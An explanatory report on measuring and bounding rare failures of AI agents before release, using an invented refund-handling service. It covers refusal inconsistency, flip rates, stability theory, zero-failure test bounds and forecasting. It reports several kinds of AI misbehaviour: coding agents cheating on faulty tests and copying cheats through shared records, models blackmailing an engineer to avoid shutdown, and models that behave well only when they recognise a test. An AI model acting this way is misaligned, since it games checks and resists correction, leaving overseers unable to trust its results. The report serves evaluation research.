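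Broadwater also shows how much depends on what counts as a failure. These are the failure rates of two of the models at temperature zero:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4 to 1 |
| Harmful replies and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11 to 1 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 to 1 |

Setting the temperature to zero makes behaviour more repeatable, but not necessarily safer. GPT-OSS 20B failed in about 8% of tries at temperature zero and about 3% at 0.8. The models in Larsen's study also gave full help least often at the highest temperature, perhaps because their replies were less coherent.

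Larsen's models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones are as inconsistent. The newer evidence concerns coding agents, not refusals. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 7% of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone, despite an instruction not to. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Inconsistency therefore persists in some recent models, though not in all. Even 100 repeats without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, which is far above the invented operator's limit.

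### Small changes to the input

Customers rarely send exactly the same request twice. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small format changes that kept the meaning switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Levy and Perl recommend a method called RoMA, which measures this kind of sensitivity in classifiers, systems that choose a label from a list and give each label a confidence score. The method has four steps, shown here for a photograph in which a network has correctly recognised a pedestrian.

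1. The tester makes many random changes to the photograph, such as added noise, none of them larger than a fixed size.
2. The network classifies each altered photograph, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), for example with the Anderson-Darling test. If they don't, the tester applies a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale to bring the scores closer to a bell curve, and checks again.
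4. From the average and spread of the scores, the tester calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the confidence at which a wrong label counts as a failure. This share is the estimated probability of failure for that photograph.

A companion method, gRoMA, repeats these steps for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. It uses only inputs that the network classified correctly before they were altered, so an operator has to count errors on unaltered inputs separately.

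Fitting a curve lets the tester estimate the probability of failures too rare to have appeared in the sample. For example, if 1,000 scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a score of 0.50 counts as a failure, the failure point is five standard deviations above the average. A normal curve then gives a failure probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. But this figure comes from the far end of the curve, where the tester has no observations. Suppose 1 change in 10,000 also makes the network fail for an unrelated reason. A sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. The scores would then still fit the curve, but the true failure rate would be about 350 times the estimate.

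Researchers have checked RoMA against exact answers, though not at such low rates. On aviation networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the truth. With language models and random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test even after the transformation, so the formal guarantee did not apply. RoMA's estimates were still close in an exhaustive check. It put the models' robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. But an error of 0.17 percentage points is 17,000 times a limit of 1 in 10 million.

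When the scores fail the test, Levy and Perl suggest either counting every possible case within a small range or choosing a different range of changes, such as replacing words with close equivalents instead of adding typing errors. The certificate must then state what it leaves out. But customers do make typing errors, and a certificate for synonyms would not cover them. The invented agent also writes text and calls tools instead of choosing from a list of labels, so it has no obvious runner-up score for a tester to record.

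A flip rate is easier to apply because it needs only the decisions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, use one for systems that advise doctors, where two hospitals may record the same patient with different units or diagnosis codes:

flip rate = cases in which the decision changes / all cases

They average this flip rate over a chosen set of changes and require the average to be below 5%. The system passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the limit, and fails only if the whole interval lies above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more cases. A measured flip rate of 4% with an interval from 3% to 5.5% would therefore be inconclusive. Any deployment gate could use this rule, which prevents a company from approving a system because of a small, lucky sample.

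The 5% limit is only a default, and in one check the same results failed at 5% but passed at 7.5%. The score also depends on which changes the tester chose, as Bellibatlu and colleagues stress, so milder changes give a better score. A system can also pass this check and still make decisions that are unstable in other ways. In a set of 99,492 hospital records, the average flip rate was 0.04%, but moving the cut-off score at which the system flags a patient changed as many as 49% of its decisions.

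The flip rate also gives a minimum error rate. If two requests mean the same thing and the agent pays one and refuses the other, at least one decision is wrong. A flip rate of 5% therefore implies an error rate of at least 2.5%, averaged over the two versions. A high flip rate can be reason enough to block a system. The agent may also make the same mistake on both versions, so a low flip rate is not enough to approve it.

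### Behaviour over time

An agent with a memory reads its own earlier actions and their results, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Tests of single requests don't detect this. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, has long dealt with systems whose output feeds back into their input. Its main tool for proving stability is the Lyapunov function.

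Engineers pick a target state, written as x = 0, and look for a quantity V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The target is stable if V never rises while the system runs, a condition that *SLyM* (2026) gives as

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and dV/dt ≤ 0

For a marble in a bowl, V could be the marble's energy. Without friction, the energy stays constant and the marble keeps rolling but never leaves the bowl. With friction, the energy falls until the marble rests at the bottom. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability* (2025) draws the same distinction between a guarantee that the system stays near its target and a stronger one that the system reaches the target.

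Any claim of stability should specify the kind of convergence and the starting states and assumptions for which it holds, as *Physical AI* (2026) recommends. The survey also distinguishes stability from safety. A self-driving car that always returns to the centre of its lane is stable, but it is unsafe if it first swerves into oncoming traffic.

Some work on AI uses the term "stability" more loosely. In *Adaptive Utility driven Resource Orchestration for Resilient AI (AURORA-AI)* (2026), a quantity based on the system's parameters fell on 47% of steps, compared with 43% for a simpler system. The paper presents this as verifying stability, but the quantity did not fall on the other 53% of steps, so it does not meet Lyapunov's condition. The new system did recover from a shock in about 20 steps instead of 70, which is a useful result.

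In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) adapt the condition to AI systems with a memory. They compare the system's behaviour at each step with its behaviour one step earlier, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A system has what they call AI dynamics stability if this divergence never grows from one step to the next, except when circumstances change. For example, a system that predicts how other road users will move may revise its predictions sharply when a truck blocks its view, but the revisions should then become smaller.

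This measure is zero when behaviour stops changing, even if that behaviour is bad. Suppose the chance that an agent makes a forbidden payment is 10%, 50%, 70%, 80% and 85% at five successive steps. The divergences between successive steps are about 0.51, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01. Because they shrink every time, the agent meets the criterion while becoming more dangerous. If it then corrected itself in a single step, the divergence would jump and the agent would fail.

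*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (Nagaraj, 2026) instead considers several models that keep adapting and influence one another, and defines V as half the sum of the squares of all their weights. V reaches zero when every weight is zero, which Nagaraj concedes is a "destroyed" model and not a desirable one. Reversing the sign of a weight can change what a model does without changing V. Nagaraj therefore suggests applying the mathematics to something smaller, such as the distance between an adaptable component and an approved version of it. Even then, V would be the same for a harmless change of tone and the loss of a safety rule if the two changes were the same size.

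Nagaraj also shows that checking the condition on the live models at regular intervals would be pointless. Once the settings are in the stable range, the condition holds whatever the weights are, and it holds by the widest margin when they have grown very large. A more useful result is that, in the equations, five models that all influence one another equally can tolerate four times as much influence as five arranged around a single hub. Models that are each stable alone can drift when linked, though Nagaraj tested this by simulating the equations and not with trained networks.

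*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) ranks individual agents on five levels by what they may change while running. An agent at the first level follows a fixed rule. At the second level it can adapt its settings and memory, at the third it can also choose between tools and strategies, at the fourth it can rearrange its workflow, and at the fifth it can revise its own goals.

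Their first theorem covers an agent that adapts its settings and switches strategies. Each strategy may be stable alone, but switching too often can undo the progress made in between. Between switches V shrinks at a rate γ, less an amount a that grows with the speed of adaptation. Each switch may multiply V by up to ν. The system settles if the average time between switches is longer than

ln ν / (γ − a)

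If V shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per minute and a switch can double V, the agent must wait about 3.5 minutes between switches on average. If adaptation halves that rate, the wait becomes about 7 minutes. A second theorem adds delays, changes of workflow and changes of goal. These all reduce the same stability margin, so an agent using a slow tool can switch less often. When Eslami and Yu simulated a small system with two strategies, the formula gave a minimum average wait of 1.3 seconds, and the system became stable at about 1.2 seconds.

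For a robot arm, the state x can be a position that engineers measure. Nobody has a comparable description of the state of an agent that handles refunds, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their assumptions may be hard to verify for language models. Even without the proof, an operator can follow their advice by requiring the agent to keep to one strategy until the case for switching exceeds a set margin, which prevents it from changing strategies too readily.

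For the invented service, V should measure harm directly, for example as the amount of money that the agent has sent without authorisation and that has not yet been recovered. A separate program could stop all payments once V reached a set amount, although that would do nothing about leaked data.

### New settings

An agent's surroundings can change its behaviour even when the model and the task stay the same. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly in teams that shared a record of their work. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said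 that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

The table gives results from several of the experiments, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other agents or acceptance | 7% |
| The sentence about acceptance, with an empty record | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
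| A teammate's cheat, accepted at first and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The reviewer in the third row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents still cheated after seeing the rejected code, perhaps because it showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less if the record labelled the cheat "accepted". After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the cheat had that label, compared with 20% when it had no label.

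Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Yet when those networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

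Repeating the solo test thousands of times would have given a precise figure of about 7%, but that figure would have been a badly wrong forecast for a team. Vaid's percentages are not forecasts for ordinary work either, because every task contained a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one experiment may not carry over to another.

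Similar spread may have occurred outside such experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that appears to have passed between agents through a message board. According to the same source, the strength of the effect is unclear because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture to make the statement trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

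An operator that gives its agents a shared memory is therefore deploying a new system, and should test the agents with that memory in place. In the invented service, agents might consult a log of earlier refunds marked "approved". Before release, the operator could add a forbidden refund to the log, also marked "approved", and count how many agents copy it. Vaid similarly recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

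Retraining can also make an old test result misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to correct earlier Claude models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on a set of these dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

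Training on scenarios so close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked better. These conversations looked quite unlike the test, but they improved the test score as much as the largest set of similar scenarios, which contained 28 times as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

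The experiments used Anthropic's own models, mainly small and mid-sized ones, and the audits cover a limited range of situations. But a developer that repairs a fault should check the repair with other tests for the same underlying problem, ones the people doing the training have not used, rather than rely on the test that revealed the fault. If the invented agent pays a fraudster and the developer retrains it on similar frauds, a lower failure rate on those frauds may mean only that the agent has learned to recognise them. The operator should also test it on frauds of a different kind.

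### Stable but harmful

A system can be steady in all of these ways and still do harm. A buyer who chose among the four models in Larsen's study by stability alone would have picked Gemma 3 12B, which refused the smallest share of harmful requests (78.5%). Qwen 3 8B refused the most (92.5%), although its replies changed label on more requests than any other model's. Four models are too few to show whether more stable models generally refuse less.

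The invented agent could have a fault that no stability test would reveal. Suppose that whenever a customer has both an old account and a new one, the agent sends the refund to the old one, which now belongs to someone else. It does this regardless of how the customer words the request, how late in the session the request comes, or whether the agent works alone or in a team. Its stability index is 1, and its flip rate and the divergence between its successive behaviours are both 0. If one task in a million involves such a customer, the agent's error rate is 100 times the stricter limit.

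Stability tests cannot detect this fault because they compare the agent's answers only with one another. To detect it, someone has to know which account is correct. Once a tester has found the fault, engineers can reproduce it at will and confirm that a repair works, because the fault is consistent. But random testing will probably miss it, since a random sample of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no such customer.

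## What testing can show about rare failures

Random testing will probably miss a fault that affects one customer in a million, but a long run without a failure still limits how common failures can be. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each task, and evaluators draw n tasks independently from real operating conditions. The agent passes any one task with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

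(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in medicine, where a trial without complications does not show that the risk is zero.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time the invented service would take to handle as many tasks |
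|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 11 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 109 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3 years |

The invented operator therefore needs about 30 million clean tests for its limit of 1 in 10 million, or 300 million for the stricter limit it should use until it has checked its reviewer. Public safety tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes them all could still fail up to 0.57% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails once in 2,000. The worse model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and the better one 77%, so a clean result does little to distinguish them. Kaur checked eight sets of tests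 and concludes that they are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A confidence of 95% means that an agent failing at exactly the allowed rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing 30 million tasks without a failure. It does not mean that the tested agent is 95% likely to be below that rate, which also depends on what people knew about it beforehand. An agent that is below the allowed rate can still fail the test. At half the allowed rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing, and at a tenth of the allowed rate, it has a 74% chance.

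### When a few tests fail

If evaluators see k failures in n tests, they can use the exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson. It is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would be only 5% likely:

sum, for i from 0 to k, of [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

This reduces to the formula for a clean run when k = 0. If the invented agent fails once in 30 million tests, the observed rate is 1 in 30 million, but the upper bound is about 1 in 6.3 million, so the agent misses its limit. A plan that allows one failure needs 47 million tests, rising to 63 million for two failures and 105 million for five.

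A good agent is more likely to pass under the larger plans. One that fails at half the allowed rate has a 57% chance of passing the test of 105 million tasks, compared with 22% for the test that allows no failures. An agent that fails at exactly the allowed rate has a 5% chance of passing either test. The operator has to choose the plan before testing, for reasons explained below.

### Why engineers doubted that testing could be enough

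Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot show very high reliability in critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system at that limit fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

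Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system in which an almost twelvefold increase in total testing time lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing.

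Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Waymo's cars have since covered roughly that distance, but mostly after release. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those.

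The operator of an agent that handles refunds can avoid part of this problem by running many copies at once. If each task takes a minute, 10,000 copies would finish 30 million tests in 50 hours. Butler and Finelli recognized that some systems can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use. By their formula, a system that receives one input a day but can be tested in a tenth of a second per input needs 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million years. They set this exception aside because flight computers receive ten or more inputs a second.

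Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that confidence then depended more on whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results could be trusted. The same applies to the invented operator, which can run 30 million tests but also has to show that they were the right tests and that someone would have noticed a failure.

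### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound doesn't use anything the operator knew about the agent before testing. Bayesian inference uses that knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the test results. But few people could justify a complete prior, and when tests produce almost no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior they chose.

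Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to driverless cars, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p. The assessor also states a lowest rate that is physically plausible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. After a clean run, that is a prior in which good systems only just meet the goal and bad ones are only just worse than the limit, where testing has the most trouble exposing them. The confidence that the rate is below p after n clean tests is then

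θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet it needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as humans. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. Here is the same calculation for the invented agent, with a limit of 1 in 10 million and a goal of 1 in a billion:

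| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 95% | None |

The method reduces the testing needed only if the operator starts out more than about 50% confident, and an operator that starts out 95% confident need not test at all. The argument is then about whether that prior confidence is justified, rather than about the test. Zhao and colleagues would accept evidence such as verification of a simple safety subsystem, simulation results, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. The invented operator can't use its spending program as evidence for the prior, because it already counted the program when it estimated that 1 in 10,000 forbidden actions causes a serious incident.

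A developer's track record is modest evidence that its next agent will fail less than once in a billion tasks. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if all of the developer's last eight agents met that goal, and nothing else is known, the next one has a 9 in 10 chance of meeting it. But the formula assumes that the new agent is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Someone would also have to establish that the earlier eight met the goal.

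Once failures have occurred, this method can require much more testing than the classical method. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, with 43 deaths on record, it needed 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim that the classical method could support with 5 billion.

Software updates also require more testing. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and its developer then changes the software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first version did, because there is no longer any direct reason to believe that the car meets the engineering goal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that carrying any evidence over between versions of machine-learned components is likely to be infeasible, since no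 one can explain how the models work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice, so operators may not be able to choose when updates happen.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes collecting the missing evidence while the system is in use, starting small and using each period of safe operation to justify a larger one. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) objects that testing cars on public roads without a safety driver is unsafe even under such schemes.

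### What can make a clean run misleading

The bound depends on the number of independent tests. Suppose evaluators write 30,000 scenarios and have a model reword each one 1,000 times. If the agent treats every version of a scenario alike, it has taken only 30,000 independent tests, and the bound is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. Unless evaluators can show that the versions fail independently, they should count scenarios rather than versions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption of independence from conservative Bayesian inference and finds that more tests without a failure can eventually reduce confidence, probably because a very long run without failures suggests that the tests are repeating one another. In that case, a few failures can support a claim of reliability better than none.

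An operator probably can't avoid long tests by having several models check one another. Butler and Finelli examined the same approach for software written by separate teams. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Models trained on similar data may well share difficulties too, so the operator has to measure how often they fail together, and those joint failures are as rare as the failures it first set out to measure.

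The tests must also resemble real use. The mix of tasks can shift, as in the earlier example of unusual tasks, and the tests may omit some tasks altogether. A clean run provides no information about the omitted tasks. To rule out a breach by testing alone, the operator would have to show that the omitted tasks make up fewer than 1 in 10 million real tasks.

Attackers choose their tasks deliberately rather than at random, so they can trigger a rare failure repeatedly. Suppose a certain request triggers a forbidden payment, but ordinary customers send it only once in a billion tasks, so the agent easily stays within its yearly allowance of 100 forbidden actions. A thief who discovers the request can send it 1,000 times, causing ten times as many forbidden actions as the allowance permits. Levy and Perl therefore exclude deliberate attacks from their proposed certificate, which covers only failures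 that arise by chance.

Testers can search for failures as an attacker would, but an unsuccessful search is evidence of safety only if the search breaks unsafe systems more often than acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of a search that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If that search fails to break a system, the result provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test meant to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. A search that would break 90% of both kinds of system provides no evidence. Testers should therefore try their methods on systems known to be unsafe and on systems known to be acceptable.

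When a harm takes several steps, the risk also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten tests at each of the four steps of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that bound for only 10 attempts. An operator can make the bound hold for more attempts by resetting the agent's memory and files after each failure.

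A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent does this. Such an agent would pass every test it recognised, so passing any number of those tests would not lower the 10%. The operator needs other evidence, such as tests that the model cannot tell from real work. Developers have begun to measure how often their models recognise tests, as the next section describes.

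### Failures that the grader misses

A clean run means only that the grader reported no failures. If the grader catches 80% of failures, the chance of a reported failure on any task is 0.8p, and the bound becomes

(1 − 0.8p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.75 / n

If only 80% of failures are reported, 30 million tests with no reported failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 in 8 million instead of 1 in 10 million. The operator then needs about 37.5 million tests to meet its limit of 1 in 10 million. This increase is modest, but calculating it requires knowing what share of failures are reported.

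The operator can estimate that figure by planting known failures among the tests. If the grader catches 80 out of 100, its true catch rate could be as low as 72%, which would raise the requirement to about 41 million tests. Keeping 95% confidence in the combined result would require somewhat more. The planted failures also have to resemble the real ones. A grader that relies on the same customer records as the agent would miss every refund sent to a customer's old account, however many tests were run.

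Graders also raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 correct tasks will produce about 3,000 false alarms in 30 million tests. At five minutes each, people would need 250 hours to check them, and they might dismiss a real failure among so many false alarms.

It is sometimes hard to tell what the right answer was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, analysts have to work out whether it would have crashed without braking. They also found that records which count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. The invented operator should therefore log wrongly refused refunds separately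 from forbidden payments.

### Testing until something passes

An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests ten such agents, for example by making minor changes that don't affect the failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one passes, the company would release it with a certificate stating 95% confidence.

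The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error by the number of attempts. A company that allows itself ten attempts must lower the permitted error for each from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the number of clean tests needed per attempt from 3/p to 5.3/p. For the invented agent, that is 53 million tests instead of 30 million. The number less than doubles because it grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

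Extending a test after an unwelcome result causes the same problem. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the exact binomial bound to certify control policies, suggests adding tests only when early results indicate that the system can still pass. That saves effort, but the usual bound assumes that evaluators fixed the number of tests in advance. Suppose the hypothetical operator runs 30 million tests, sees one failure, and continues to 47 million, the number required with one failure. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The operator can plan for the extension by allowing 2.5% error at each stage. It would then require 37 million tests with no failures or, if there is one, 56 million tests in total with no second failure.

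Evaluators who check for many kinds of failure face a similar risk. If they report 20 upper bounds, each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64% when the results are independent. To be 95% confident in the whole list, they can allow each bound a 0.25% chance of error, which exactly doubles the number of failure-free trials each bound needs. A gate that requires an agent to pass all 20 tests does not need this correction to keep unsafe agents out, because an agent that is unsafe in one respect must still pass the test for it. Unsafe agents are more likely to get through if evaluators accept agents that pass only most of the tests, or choose which tests count after seeing the results.

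All of these corrections depend on the number of attempts, so the company has to record every test it starts, including those it abandons.

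## Predicting failures before release

The hypothetical operator needs about 30 million tests without a forbidden action to show by sampling alone that its agent meets a limit of 1 in 10 million tasks. Most developers run far fewer tests, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from smaller samples. One method is to measure how close each tested request came to causing a failure and extrapolate from the worst ones. Another is to replay real conversations with the new model. A third is to search for severe failures in steps, tracking how unlikely each step was.

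### Extrapolating from the worst requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicted failures that had not yet appeared in its tests. It based the predictions on elicitation probabilities, the chance that each fixed request produces an unwanted reply.

A tester can calculate the chance of one exact reply without sending the request many times. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the tester can multiply the probabilities of the pieces that make up the reply. This works even if the chance is one in a million and the reply never appears in testing.

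The prediction then takes four steps.

1. The tester converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). A higher score means a more dangerous request.
2. The tester takes the ten highest scores and works out, for each, what share of the tested requests scored at least that high.
3. The tester plots the logarithm of that share against the score and fits a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b.
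4. The tester extends the line to shares too small to appear in the test, such as 1 in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a nearly straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assumed that their scores followed this pattern, and most of their data came close to it.

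If Q is the score that only 1 request in n reaches, the share is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The last formula should have +b where the paper prints −b. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of producing a forbidden payment, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. With natural logarithms, their scores are −2.63 and −2.44, and the line through them has a ≈ −12.6 and b ≈ −37.8. For the worst request in 100,000, Q is about −2.08, which converts back to a chance of about 1 in 3,000. The formula as printed would give 98%.

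The worst request matters most when a single failure would be a disaster. The invented operator has a limit on the total number of forbidden actions, so it needs to add up the chances of failure across all requests. If the line in this example held, the most dangerous 1% of requests would cause about 62 forbidden actions in a billion tasks. A limit of 1 in 10 million allows 100 a year, so 62 would be within it, but the stricter limit allows only 10. About nine-tenths of the 62 would come from requests between the worst in 100 and the worst in 100,000, so the result depends little on the far end of the line. The operator could estimate directly from the test how much the other 99% of requests would add to the total.

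### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

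The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so the predictions that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by well over 100-fold on average. The method's predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest. Underestimates are more dangerous when deciding whether to deploy, because they could let an unsafe system through, while overestimates lead to extra testing.

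Predictions of the chance of at least one failure among many requests were off by about 20-fold on average. These predictions are closer to what the invented operator needs, but with an error that large, its figure of 62 forbidden actions could mean anywhere from 3 to 1,200. The operator could not tell from this whether its agent met either limit, but it would know that it had to examine the requests near the top of the list more closely.

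The method did better in a different experiment, which asked a model to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as resisting a shutdown. Jones and colleagues varied the background instructions 100,000 times and predicted how likely the model was to choose the misaligned action under the worst instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points. But they caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it is free to act.

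The shortcut for small probabilities is harder to use with an agent, because it gives the chance of one exact text, and an agent that reasons at length before acting can reach the same forbidden payment by many routes. The operator would have to sample instead, and measuring a chance of 1 in a million takes millions of tries for each request. Jones and colleagues tested predictions based on sampling, with 100 to 500 tries per request, but these cover only failures that are already fairly likely on the worst requests. When the worst request in deployment would cause the failure more than half the time, but no test request did so that often, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

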